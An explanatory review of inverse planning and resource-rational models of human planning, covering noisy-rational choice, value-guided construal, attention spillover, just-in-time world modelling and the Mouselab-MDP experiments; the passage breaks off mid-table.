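# Inferring Goals from Agents Who Plan with Limited Computation

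## What does it mean to explain a bad plan as good use of limited thinking?

Inverse planning means inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. The observer, who may be a person or a computer program, considers which goals would have led a planner to act as the agent did. Psychologists use the method to model how people read one another's intentions. Computer scientists call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and try to estimate, from examples of behaviour, how much an agent values each outcome.

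Either way, the observer needs some account of how an agent's goals lead to its actions. The usual account has been that agents plan perfectly, or would if not for random errors. Real people fall short in more regular ways, such as skipping options that take effort to work out or planning only a few steps ahead. Resource-rational analysis, a method from cognitive science, explains such behaviour as the best use an agent could make of limited attention, memory and thinking time. Working backwards from the behaviour, an observer might use this kind of explanation to infer both what the agent wanted and how hard it found thinking.

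### Tasks, goals and the planner in between

The standard formal description of a task in this field is the Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the possible states of the world, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability that an action moves the world from one state to another, and the rewards or costs the agent collects. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) gives golf as an example. The state records the hole, the score, the stroke number and where the ball lies. An action is a choice of club and shot, and the harder the shot, the less certain its landing place. Each shot has a cost of 1, so a rational player tries to take as few as possible.

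The reward function is the rule that sets the rewards, and it formally represents the agent's goals. To choose what to do, the agent also needs the value of each action, usually written Q, which is the total reward it can expect if it takes that action now and acts sensibly afterwards. Planning consists of working out Q, which takes a lot of computation in all but small tasks.

Inverse planning starts from the behaviour and applies Bayes' rule:

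P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal), the prior, is how likely the observer thought each goal was before seeing any actions. P(actions | goal), the likelihood, is how likely an agent with that goal was to act as this one did. The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The likelihood comes from a model of planning. In the first experiment of Baker and colleagues, 16 people watched an animated dot move through a grid of 17 by 9 squares, with three marked goals and a wall, and rated which goal it was heading for. When the wall was solid, the ratings reflected that a dot on its way round could equally well have been heading for either of two goals on the far side, A or B. When the wall had a gap, the same steps counted against B, because a sensible route to B would have gone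 through the gap.

That inference depends on the assumption that the dot noticed the gap. Baker and colleagues make this assumption by having the agents in their model see the whole maze. An agent that overlooked the gap would take the long way round to B, and an observer using their model would count the detour as evidence that the agent wanted something other than B.

### Perfect planners and noisy planners

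The simplest planner to assume is an optimal one, which always takes an action with the highest Q. Ho and Griffiths (2021) explain in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that this assumption is appealing because an observer who knows what an agent values can use it to predict the agent's behavior in any new situation. But people do not behave this way, as psychologists led by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky began to document in the 1970s. This is a serious problem for inverse planning. An optimal planner never makes mistakes, so after a single wrong turn the observer assigns zero probability to the agent's true goal, and no later evidence can raise it.

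The usual repair is the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model, which takes its name from a formula in statistical physics:

P(action) = exp(β × Q(action)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a)), summing over every available action a

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) traces the model to work by Luce in 1959 and by Ziebart and colleagues in 2010. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 it chooses blindly, with equal chances for everything, and as β grows without limit it becomes an optimal planner. In between, mistakes happen, but the chance of one falls exponentially with what it costs the agent. With only two options, A and B, the formula reduces to

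P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (Q(A) − Q(B))))

so that only the gap in value matters.

This lets the observer keep considering the true goal after the agent makes a mistake, but it explains little about why agents make mistakes. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. If the observer's model allows her only one fixed destination, the observer can explain her path only by assuming that she has a low β and is erratic. They addressed this by allowing more complex goals. In one version of their model, agents can change their minds, and in another they can have an errand to run on the way. The version with changing goals matched people's ratings best in the first experiment. Another approach is to leave the goals as they are and change the model of how the agent plans.

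A choice between two shops shows why one might explain a bad plan as good use of limited thinking. Suppose shop A is worth 10 to a walker, shop B is worth 6, and both are equally far away. When both are in view, the walker picks A 9 times in 10. Suppose the streets are then rearranged so that finding the way to A takes a search through several turns, while the way to B remains obvious and the distances stay equal. The walker now picks A only 2 times in 10.

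The value gap is 4 in both layouts. Fitting the formula gives β = ln(9)/4, about 0.55, for the first layout and β = ln(0.25)/4, about −0.35, for the second. A negative β describes somebody who seeks out the worse option. An observer who uses one β for both layouts, and has seen equally many walks in each, will settle on about 0.05. That value predicts that the walker picks A 55 per cent of the time in either layout, which is too low for the first and too high for the second.

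Better fitting can't fix this, because the Boltzmann model treats errors as random noise. With a positive β, it always predicts that people choose the better of two options more than half the time. When most people err in the same direction, the model must therefore be wrong about either their competence or what they want.

This also matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers tune a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the Boltzmann model as standard there. Developers typically keep β fixed, which treats errors as uniform noise. Horter and colleagues offer the Linda problem as a counterexample. People read about an outspoken woman with a history of activism and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller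 who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the feminist bank teller, although that cannot be the more likely option. Horter and colleagues propose lowering β for any choice that a second language model flags as probably biased, and in their tests this made the tuned model less prone to prefer biased answers. This seems a sensible way to limit the damage from bad data, but lowering β towards zero only makes a choice count for less, and the observer still learns nothing from it about how the person was thinking.

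### Putting a price on thought

Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015), in *Computational rationality*, imagine a driver on the way to an important presentation who sees a traffic jam ahead, with the last exit for several miles coming up. If the driver compared every way the next hour might unfold, they would miss the exit. So besides choosing a route, the driver has to choose how long to think, how far ahead to look, and what to think about. Gershman and colleagues treat these choices as decisions with their own benefits and drawbacks. More thought improves the eventual action by less and less, while the harm from delay keeps growing, so past some point further thought does more harm than good.

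Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this into a general method. They suppose that a mind has a stock of heuristics, meaning procedures for reaching a judgement or a decision, and they define the resource-rational heuristic as the one that maximises

E[u(result)] − E[cost(t, ρ, λ)]

The first term is the expected utility of the heuristic's result. The second is the expected value of the mental capacity the heuristic uses, which depends on how long it runs (t), how much capacity it occupies (ρ), and what a unit of capacity is worth per unit of time (λ). This value counts against the heuristic because attention used on this decision is not available for the next one. The maximum is taken only over procedures the brain can carry out.

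One of their illustrations is a person who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75 whatever happens, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. If examining each gamble takes effort, stopping there can be the best available policy, even though an optimal planner without that constraint would be careless to stop, since a later gamble might pay more.

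The method itself has five steps:

1. State the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, and what would count as solving it.
2. Propose a class of procedures that the mind might use, with the cost of each and the benefit of a more accurate answer.
3. Find the procedure in that class with the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. Where they disagree, revise the assumed problem or the assumed limits and go round again, stopping when the assumptions are realistic enough.

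The fifth step deserves some suspicion because a modeller who may keep adjusting the costs can make many bad plans come out as optimal. Lieder and Griffiths call the approach a "methodological device" for turning assumptions about mental limits into exact models, and say that it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. Some of the evidence they review goes against strict optimality. In simple perceptual tasks, for instance, people gather more information before deciding than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would warrant.

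A model can also treat an agent as limited without claiming that it uses its limits well. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives its model agent a search budget, which is the maximum number of states it may examine before it must act. The agent carries out the partial plan it has found, then searches again from its new position. In one puzzle, an agent that wants a blue gem needs to collect two more keys first, but it spends its only key on a door that brings it nearer and permanently locks itself out. An observer who assumes a limited budget can still work out which gem the agent wanted, because a short-sighted planner could easily make this mistake, though an optimal one never would. Across a range of such puzzles, the method inferred goals more accurately than a Bayesian version of IRL, often with far less computation.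 However, the model draws the search budget at random. For the agent to be "resource-rational", the budget would have to be adjusted to the value of further search.

### Where the idea came from

This idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) to replace the all-calculating "economic man" with a chooser whose rationality fits the information and computing power that real organisms have. Simon noted that part of what economists call the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism," since a limit on computation constrains a choice just as a limit on running speed does. Such a chooser considers only some of the options and may settle for the first that is good enough, a policy now known as satisficing. In chess, eight moves by each side allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations. By looking only for clearly won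 positions, Simon reduced the number worth examining to below 100 in two sample positions.

Simon said explicitly that such shortcuts may not be the best possible, even for a mind of that capacity. The stronger claim of optimality came from other work. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as maximising expected utility with the costs of deliberation included. But as Russell and Subramanian (1995) explain in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, finding the ideal amount of thought for each decision itself takes thought, and is often harder than the decision. They proposed judging programs instead of single decisions. An agent is bounded-optimal if its program does as well as any other program that the same machine could run in the same environment. Some program always meets this standard, which nobody can say of perfect rationality outside trivial tasks.

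Lieder and Griffiths apply this standard to people. They combine it with rational analysis, a method John Anderson developed in 1990 that explains thinking as a good adaptation to the environment while assuming as little as possible about mental limits. They also address the worry about thinking about thinking. In their view, evolution, childhood development and learning have mostly solved the maximisation problem in advance, and people use the resulting rules of thumb instead of solving it in their heads. They relax the standard further by requiring only that a heuristic be the best given what experience has so far revealed about the world.

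The same programme also goes by other names. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) present their version as an application of Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. Gershman and colleagues also use the term "computational rationality", for choosing the action with the highest expected utility after accounting for the computation required. These approaches differ only slightly from resource-rational analysis, and the differences do not affect this discussion. Researchers have since begun using such models to infer an agent's hidden limits from its behaviour. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes this growing body of work, which treats apparent irrationality as a rational response to those limits. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, report that recent AI alignment proposals also use the idea, because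 the people whose wishes a system is supposed to serve have limited minds and perhaps inconsistent preferences.

### The two shops again

Suppose finding the way to A takes mental effort that lowers A's value to the walker by c, while finding the way to B takes none. With β still at 0.55, the value from the layout in which both shops were in view, c has to be about 6.5 for the walker to pick A 2 times in 10. Shop A is then worth 10 − 6.5 = 3.5 before the search begins, against 6 for B, so going to B is reasonable even though the walker likes A as much as before.

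| Assumed planner | Share choosing A, both in view | Share choosing A, search needed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | 90% | 20% |
| Optimal | 100% | 100% |
| Noisy-rational, β = 0.55 | 90% | 90% |
| Noisy-rational, β = 0.05 | 55% | 55% |
| β = 0.55 with a thinking cost of 6.5 on A | 90% | 20% |

The last row still uses the Boltzmann formula, but the value that goes into it now accounts for the effort of planning. Much current work takes this approach. For example, *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to the values that a planner with a short horizon and a small memory would compute, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate the horizon and the memory.

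If an observer does not know the walker's tastes, the conclusion about which shop the walker prefers depends on the planner the observer assumes. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely at the outset: A is worth 10 and B 6, or the other way round. In the layout that needs a search, the observer sees two walks to A and eight to B. Under the noisy-rational model with β = 0.55, each walk shifts the odds by a factor of nine towards the shop chosen, so with six more walks to B than to A, the odds that the walker prefers B are over 500,000 to 1. An observer who assigns the search a penalty of 6.5 concludes from the same walks that the walker prefers A, at odds of about 730 to 1. This conclusion rests mainly on the two trips to A. A walker who preferred B would go through the search to reach A only about once in 325 walks, whereas eight easy trips to B are roughly what the observer would expect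 from either kind of walker.

Both observers are very confident, and they cannot both be right. The good fit in the table doesn't show which one is, since a model with two adjustable numbers can always match two frequencies. A walker who dislikes turning corners, or who often forgets that shop A exists, would make the same choices. The penalty for thinking is more than an arbitrary adjustment when it leads to further predictions, for instance that it will grow with the number of turns and shrink once the walker has learned the way. The case for the resource-rational planner therefore depends on whether observers who assume it can infer from real behaviour what people want, and how large their penalty for thinking is, more accurately than observers who assume perfect planning or noise.

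## How do people simplify a task before they plan?

In the example of the two shops, the penalty of 6.5 for thinking came from the same choices that it had to explain. To predict such a penalty in advance, an observer needs a theory of what makes planning hard. Planning may be hard because it requires keeping details in mind, and people may drop most of the details before they start. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) gives the example of a driver who wants to overtake on the highway. The driver has to think about the car ahead and a car in the passing lane, but can ignore a car parked at the side of the road.

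Older theories of problem-solving mostly assumed that people keep the whole task in mind and save effort by considering only some plans. A chess player, for instance, would have the whole board in mind but examine only some sequences of moves. In *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021, published in *Nature* in 2022), Ho, Abel and colleagues proposed that people also save effort by simplifying the task itself. They call the simplified task a construal, and their theory of how people choose one is value-guided construal.

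### Choose, plan, act

The theory starts from a Markov decision process and breaks its rules into separate cause-and-effect relationships. In a living room, one relationship might be that walking into the couch stops you, and another that pulling the coffee table moves it. A construal c is any subset of these relationships. Each relationship φ gives a probability for every possible next state, and the agent's simplified picture of the world multiplies together the ones it has kept:

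P_c(next state | state, action) ∝ Π φ_i(next state | state, action), over every relationship i in c

A construal keeps the states, actions and rewards of the real task. An agent therefore wants the same things whichever construal it adopts, and only its beliefs about what will happen change.

Having chosen a construal, the agent works out the best plan for the simplified task, written π_c, and then carries out that plan in the real one. Someone who plans to drag the coffee table backwards without thinking of the couch may have a perfect plan for a room with no couch in it, and will still trip over the couch. Ho and colleagues therefore judge a construal by how its plan turns out in reality. They define the value of representation as

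VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

U(π_c) is the total reward the agent can expect if it follows π_c in the real task from its starting point. C(c) is the penalty for holding the construal in mind, which Ho and colleagues set to the number of relationships in c. In their mazes, each step also carries a penalty of 1, so noticing one more obstacle is worthwhile only if it saves more than one step.

The theory leaves some room for error in the choice of construal:

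P(c) ∝ exp(VOR(c) / α)

This is the Boltzmann formula applied to construals instead of actions, with 1/α in place of β. Ho and colleagues fixed α at 0.1 before they ran their experiments. They sum P(c) over all construals that contain a given obstacle to get the probability that the agent has that obstacle in mind, which they can compare with what people report.

### A maze with two obstacles

Suppose a maze contains two obstacles. X stands in the middle of the direct route, and Y stands in a corner that no sensible route goes near. If an agent notices neither obstacle, it heads straight for the goal, bumps into X, has to go round it and arrives after 12 steps. If it notices X, it goes round it from the start and arrives after 8. Noticing Y doesn't change the route.

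| Obstacles in the construal | Steps in the real maze | Value at a cost of 1 per obstacle | Value at a cost of 5 per obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| X | 8 | −9 | −13 |
| Y | 12 | −13 | −17 |
| X and Y | 8 | −10 | −18 |

When the penalty for noticing an object is 1, the best construal contains X alone. When the penalty is 5, the agent does best to ignore everything and accept the bump, because noticing X saves only 4 steps. The best choice changes at a penalty of exactly 4.

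With a cost of 1 and α at 0.1, the agent is about 22,000 times as likely to choose the construal with X alone as the one with both obstacles. If α were 1, the agent would include X about 95 per cent of the time and Y about 27 per cent. This noisier agent would often include a useless obstacle but seldom leave out an important one.

The agent that takes 12 steps wants to reach the goal just as much as the agent that takes 8. An observer who assumed that both could see X would misinterpret the longer trip, as with the dot that overlooked the gap in the wall. A later section covers whether observers do better when they allow for a construal, but we first need to know whether people construe tasks this way at all.

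### What people noticed in the mazes

Ho and colleagues had online participants steer a blue dot through mazes of 11 by 11 squares. Every maze had black walls in the shape of a cross at its centre and seven blue obstacles, whose positions changed from maze to maze. In the first experiment, 161 people each solved 12 mazes. After each maze, they saw it again with one obstacle highlighted at a time, and rated on an eight-point scale how aware of each obstacle they had been at any point.

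The ratings followed the theory's predictions. On awareness ratings rescaled from 0 to 1, an obstacle whose predicted probability was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.13 higher. The result was similar (0.12) among 162 people who had to plan the whole route in advance because the obstacles vanished from the screen after the first move.

One weakness of these results is that people may simply notice whatever lies near their path, and obstacles near the path are often the ones that matter. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four "critical" mazes in which an obstacle far from the best route determined which route was best. Ho's lecture *Making Sense of Intelligence, both natural and artificial* compares this to a truck blocking a distant bridge, which matters to a traveller because it makes them go another way. After these mazes, 78 participants saw two possible positions for an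 obstacle and had to say which one had been real. The theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence.

Two more experiments, with 167 and 179 people, measured attention during planning. The obstacles were invisible until participants moved the mouse over them, and the theory predicted which ones they would uncover and how long they would look.

Ho and colleagues compared their theory with ten alternative predictors. Two came from search algorithms that try out promising routes and run into obstacles. Two more came from the successor representation, a record of which places an agent expects to visit from its current one. The other six were measures such as an obstacle's distance from the start, the goal or the path. The version of their theory used here lets the agent revise its construal at every step and penalizes it only for the details it adds.

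They put all the predictors into one regression, removed each in turn, and recorded how much the Akaike information criterion (AIC) went up. AIC measures how badly a model fits, with a penalty for extra terms, so a large rise means that the regression needed the missing predictor. A selection of the results:

| Measure | Rise without value-guided construal | Largest rise without a rival | That rival |
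|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness, initial experiment | 499 | 1,080 | Distance from the path taken |
| Awareness after planning, before most of the route | 204 | 244 | Distance from the best path |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 | Distance from the path taken |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 | Distance from the path taken |
| Uncovering with the mouse, initial mazes | 292 | 163 | Distance from the best path |
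| Uncovering with the mouse, critical mazes | 181 | 94 | Lying on the route through an empty maze |

In the ordinary mazes, distance from the path explained people's awareness better than the theory did, but the theory did better in the critical mazes and the mouse experiments. This is good evidence that people notice distant obstacles when they matter, though much of it comes from only four mazes.

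Two control experiments suggest that recall accuracy is a better sign than reported awareness of which obstacles people used in planning. In one, new participants looked at the critical mazes for as long as earlier participants had spent planning, but were only waiting for a red dot to appear. In the other, they followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path, making the same moves without planning them. Both groups then answered the same questions about the obstacles. When Ho and colleagues added these answers to the regression, the theory's coefficient for recall accuracy fell only slightly, from 0.65 to 0.58, while its coefficient for awareness fell from 0.175 to 0.054. People's reports of awareness therefore seem to depend a good deal on looking and moving.

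Experiments with other kinds of task give similar evidence. *Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) describes three perception experiments, including one in which people picked out the dominant colour in an array of circles. When the task demanded little, people's answers looked as if they had kept only a summary of what they saw. As the demands rose, their answers were best explained by their keeping the two leading candidates, and finally the whole distribution. *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026) reports a causal-learning experiment in which 70 people chose how finely to observe a set of flasks. A medium level of detail was enough for the task, and participants increasingly chose it, using it for 43 per cent of their decisions overall. But they chose the fine level for 38 per cent, so they often took in more detail than they needed.

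### Habits of construal

People may carry over a construal that worked well in one task to another where it works badly. In the 1940s the psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, some matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to mount the lit candle on a wall. The solution is to empty the box, tack it to the wall and stand the candle in it. People kept missing this because they thought of the box only as a container, a mistake psychologists call functional fixedness.

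*Rational simplification and rigidity in human planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023) attributes functional fixedness to the effort of representing details, which the earlier theory also included, and the effort of switching between kinds of representation. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Ho gives the example of a building blocking a walker's path. The walker could think of it as a network of rooms and corridors that might offer a way through, but thinking of it as one large obstacle is simpler and usually works just as well.

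The experiments used mazes made of notched blocks. Participants could treat the blocks as solid or keep track of the notches too, which took more effort. The notches were no help in the early mazes but offered shortcuts in later ones. People tended to ignore the notches at first and to keep ignoring them when they could have used the shortcuts. In the first study, 377 people solved 12 training mazes and 8 test mazes. Training strongly affected their behavior in the test mazes (coefficient −1.90, standard error 0.17), though this effect shrank somewhat as the trials went on. A second study had 294 participants.

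Ho, Cohen and Griffiths modelled each person as choosing before every maze between a construal with only blocks and one with blocks and notches. The model that included both costs best explained people's choices and also helped explain their reaction times.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that noticing the notches saves 3 steps in each test maze but takes effort equivalent to 2 steps, for a net gain of 1. Suppose also that switching to the new construal takes a one-time effort equivalent to 4 steps. Switching isn't worth it for a single maze, but over eight mazes it would gain 8 steps for that effort of 4, so a person who knew what was coming should switch immediately. But somebody who has stopped looking at notches has no easy way to find out that they have become useful. Keeping the old construal can therefore be reasonable given what the person knows, even when switching would have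 worked out better.

"Switching cost" may be just another name for habit. The reaction times are slight evidence that it isn't, because they indicate effort independently of people's choices. Either way, a person's route depends partly on the mazes that came before, so an observer who studies only the current maze will miss part of the explanation.

### Obstacles that people notice together

The value of representation applies a separate penalty to each detail an agent keeps in mind. An agent that uses it to choose details can therefore keep one obstacle in mind and ignore the one right beside it without any extra penalty. Human attention doesn't seem to be that precise.

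Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues (2026), in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, reanalysed the awareness ratings from the first two maze experiments. They also tested 35 new participants in a laboratory, using an eye tracker to check that they kept looking at the centre of the maze. They justify relying on awareness ratings throughout by showing that, in the earlier data, the ratings for each obstacle correlated at 0.86 with how accurately people recalled it.

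People were more aware of an obstacle when they were more aware of its two nearest neighbours. In the initial experiment, the coefficients for those neighbours were 0.26 and 0.29, while those for the two most distant obstacles were −0.13. This pattern remained after da Silva Castanheira and colleagues removed everything value-guided construal could explain. Attention to an important obstacle apparently extends to unimportant ones nearby.

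People's ratings were also closer to the ideal construal when the important obstacles were all in the left half of the maze or all in the right half. People were faster in these mazes and stayed closer to the best path. This fits earlier vision research, which found that people can concentrate on one side of what they see. Grouping the obstacles in the upper or lower half had no consistent effect.

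To build this into the theory, da Silva Castanheira and colleagues averaged each obstacle's predicted probability with those of its neighbours:

new P(obstacle) = (P(obstacle) + mean P of the neighbours within three squares) / 2

If an irrelevant obstacle has a probability of 0.1 and its only neighbour, a relevant one, has 0.9, both end up at 0.5. This "spotlight" model fitted the awareness ratings better than the original in all three sets of data, by 85, 203 and 71 points on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure similar to AIC. In the laboratory data, the improvement came entirely from mazes with important obstacles on both sides. When the important obstacles were all on one side, the original model fitted better by 42 points.

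The spotlight model computes the ideal construal first and then blurs it. In a fully resource-rational account, the agent would choose which obstacles to attend to knowing that its attention will spill over. It might, for instance, prefer a slightly longer route whose obstacles are all close together.

People also differed a good deal. Some attended mainly to one side of the maze whether or not the important obstacles were there, and those who did so in one type of maze tended to do so in the other (correlation 0.88). Giving each person a spotlight of their own width improved the fit much further, although each person completed few trials and seven of the 35 showed no pattern from which to set a width. An observer would have to estimate differences like these to measure a person's attentional biases, which a later section discusses.

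People solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal construal, which is the opposite of what one would expect if good construals make planning easier. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues suggest that other influences, such as having the obstacles on one side, affect both awareness and speed. Participants also solved 95 per cent of the mazes with little deviation from the best path, so poor construals can't have caused much bad planning.

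### Does finding the best construal require solving the whole task?

To know the value of a construal, an agent has to know how the resulting plan would turn out in the full task. But an agent that could work this out would not need to simplify. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that an exact search for the best construal takes more computation than planning with all the objects from the start. In the 2022 mazes, for example, seven obstacles allow 2⁷ = 128 construals. Ho and colleagues' program made a plan for each construal and tested it in the full maze, which took far more work than planning once with all seven obstacles would have.

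Ho and colleagues reply that their theory specifies which construal an ideal agent with limited capacity would use. They say explicitly that their calculation is not a model of how people arrive at a construal, and they leave that question to later research. In his lecture, Ho adds that an agent could find a good approximation by starting from an empty construal and searching through progressively more detailed ones.

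This answers the objection about circularity, since people can meet a standard without calculating it, as Lieder and Griffiths argue about heuristics in general. It does not fully answer the objection about computation. The value of representation includes a penalty for holding details in mind but none for finding out which details to hold, even though both use some of a mind's limited computation.

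Chen and colleagues propose a procedure that keeps both costs low. Their "just-in-time" agent begins with only its own position, the goal and the fixed walls in mind. It plans a route and follows it in imagination, checking each step against the maze in front of it. When the imagined route runs into an obstacle, the agent adds that obstacle to its construal and plans again. It also gradually forgets obstacles it noted some time ago. In the maze with X and Y, this agent would plan the direct route, run into X, add X and plan a way round without ever coming across Y. It plans only twice to reach the construal that is best at a cost of 1 per obstacle, whereas the exhaustive method plans with all four construals.

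The two accounts disagree in some other cases, such as when two routes look equally good at first but an obstacle blocks one of them further along. The ideal construal always includes that obstacle, because an agent unaware of it might take the blocked route. The just-in-time agent discovers the obstacle only if it happens to imagine that route.

Chen and colleagues reanalysed the maze experiments and found that their model and value-guided construal predicted recall about equally well, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93 respectively. Their model was clearly better at predicting which obstacles people uncovered with the mouse (0.88 against 0.65 in one experiment, and 0.95 against 0.74 in the other).

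They also ran a new experiment for which the models make different predictions. People saw a ball above an array of obstacles and predicted which of five buckets it would fall into. The ball would hit some obstacles without this changing which bucket it fell into. Other obstacles made a large difference to the outcome, but the ball would hit them only about half the time. Value-guided construal predicts that people will leave out the obstacles that change nothing. But people remembered those obstacles well, and better than the ones that could change the outcome. The correlation between predicted and actual recall was 0.84 for the just-in-time model and −0.65 for value-guided construal.

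Participants in this test made predictions and had no route to plan, so it bears less directly on planning than the maze data do. It still illustrates the objection, because a person must imagine the ball hitting an obstacle to learn that the obstacle makes no difference, and by then they already have it in mind.

Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on 40 randomly generated mazes, penalizing each method for computation as well as for the number of objects it represented. The just-in-time method did best under most combinations of penalties. Value-guided construal won only when there was no penalty for computation and a small one for holding objects in mind. Under resource-rational analysis, the just-in-time method is therefore easier to defend as rational, at least in unfamiliar mazes that remain in full view. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people in a familiar town may recall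 a ready-made set of landmarks before they imagine any route. A complete theory would probably combine the two ideas.

The older theory, value-guided construal, may often be accurate enough for an observer who only wants to know what an agent is likely to have in mind, since the two models' predictions for recall in the mazes correlated at 0.95. But in cases like the two routes, an observer who relies on it will assume that the agent knew one route was blocked, when the agent may never have considered that route.

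## How do people decide how far to think ahead?

A construal determines which details an agent keeps in mind, but not how far ahead it looks. A walker who has noticed every building that matters might still plan one turn ahead or ten. With three options at each of ten turns, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible routes. Nobody checks them all, and when a person stops checking affects which route they take.

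An observer could assume that the agent plans to a fixed depth, or to a random one, like the search budget in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model. To predict how far ahead a resource-rational agent will plan, the observer needs a theory of what one more step of planning is worth.

### Thinking as a series of choices

After each step of thought, an agent can either think one step more or act on the best plan it has found so far. What it learns from one step affects whether the next is worthwhile, so thinking is a sequence of decisions, much like walking through a maze. A meta-level Markov decision process describes this sequence. It has the same parts as an ordinary Markov decision process, but they refer to the agent's thinking:

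- The states are beliefs, meaning what the agent has worked out so far about its options.
- The actions are computations, such as working out what lies beyond the next turn. One further action stops the thinking and carries out the plan that currently looks best.
- The transition probabilities describe how a computation may change the agent's beliefs, since the agent can't know in advance what it will find.
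- Each computation has a price, λ. Stopping pays the expected value of the chosen plan, which counts the rewards the agent has already worked out and an average for those it hasn't.

A policy for this process is a rule for what to think about next and when to stop. The best policy maximises the expected value of the plan minus the total penalty for the thinking behind it. Planning depth results from the policy and depends on what the agent discovers while planning, so it is not fixed in advance.

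The value of computation is the advantage of thinking over stopping. For a belief state b and a computation c, it is

VOC(b, c) = Q(b, c) − Q(b, stop)

Q(b, c) is the reward the agent can expect, minus a penalty for thinking, if it performs computation c now and thinks sensibly from then on. The agent should perform c only if Q(b, c) is higher than the reward it expects from acting without further thought, and no other computation offers more. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) explains that the value of a computation depends on whether new information could change the agent's decision, and how much better the new decision would be.

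Suppose an agent can go left or right. It knows that left pays 5. Right pays −10, −5, 5 or 10 with equal probability, so its expected value is 0, and an agent that acts now goes left. If the agent first works out what right pays, it will change its mind only on finding the 10. It can then expect

¾ × 5 + ¼ × 10 = 6.25

Looking improves the outcome by 1.25 on average. If the agent loses 1 point for looking, the value of computation is 0.25, so it should look. If it loses 2 points, the value is −0.75, and it should go left without looking. Its preferences are the same in both cases, but in the second it will miss a 10 one time in four. An observer who assumed that the agent knew about the 10 would conclude that it preferred the left for some other reason.

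Several looks can be worthwhile together even when no single look is. Suppose now that going left gives a reward of 10, and that the path to the right has two hidden rewards in a row, each drawn from the same four values. After one look, the expected total on the right is at most 10, no better than going left, because the reward still hidden averages 0. A "myopic" agent, which values each look as if it had to act immediately afterwards, therefore never starts looking. But if the first look reveals a 5 or a 10, a second look may show that the right-hand path is better. An agent that allows for this should start looking if each look reduces its total reward by less than about 0.83.

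### Watching people plan with a mouse

Many trains of thought can lead to the same action, so it is hard to tell from behaviour alone how somebody planned. *A resource-rational analysis of human planning* introduced Mouselab-MDP, a task that makes more of the planning process visible. It adapts an older method in which people clicked on the cells of a table to reveal the payoffs of gambles.

In the new task, people move a cartoon spider through a web of grey circles. Each circle hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, and people try to collect the most points in three moves. Before moving, they can click on a circle to reveal its value, but each click makes them wait three seconds. A click represents one step of thought, and the wait represents the effort that step takes. There are only eight routes through the web, but more than 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks.

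The group that designed the task published four larger experiments in 2022. They computed the best clicking policy for each price of a click and compared people's clicks with it. They also tested 48 combinations of simpler rules, such as stopping once a path is good enough or never looking beyond a certain depth. They judged each model by how well it predicted clicks not used to fit it.

In the first experiment, 95 people each played 25 rounds. On average, they earned 0.92 fewer points per round than the best policy would have earned with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than random clicking. On 81.5 per cent of clicks, they continued along a path with the highest expected value so far, a strategy called best-first search. The optimal policy did this on 75 to 100 per cent of clicks, depending on the price per click, and random clicking did it on 52 per cent.

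The optimal policy follows best-first search less closely when the penalty for each click is small, because it is then worth checking unexplored paths in case one is exceptionally good. People who clicked more did stick less strictly to the path that looked best (correlation −0.48). This is a more demanding test than the overall match, because plain best-first search gives no reason to expect the pattern.

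People differed more from the optimal policy in when they stopped planning. The optimal policy's decision to stop depends mainly on how much better the best path is than the next best. In a regression, this gap had a coefficient of 4.64 for the optimal policy but only 1.68 for people, who gave relatively more weight to the best path's own value. When the researchers fitted the models to each person separately, the optimal model fit best for 45 people, a version of best-first search for 41, and other models for nine.

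The second experiment tested whether people would change their strategy to suit the task. Its 298 participants chose among four separate paths of five steps each, and the researchers varied where the large gains and losses could lie:

| Location of the large gains and losses | Search order close to the optimal policy |
|---|---|
| First step of each path | Breadth-first: check the start of every path before going deeper |
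| Any step | Best-first: continue along whichever path looks best so far |
| Last step of each path | Depth-first: follow a path to its end before trying another |

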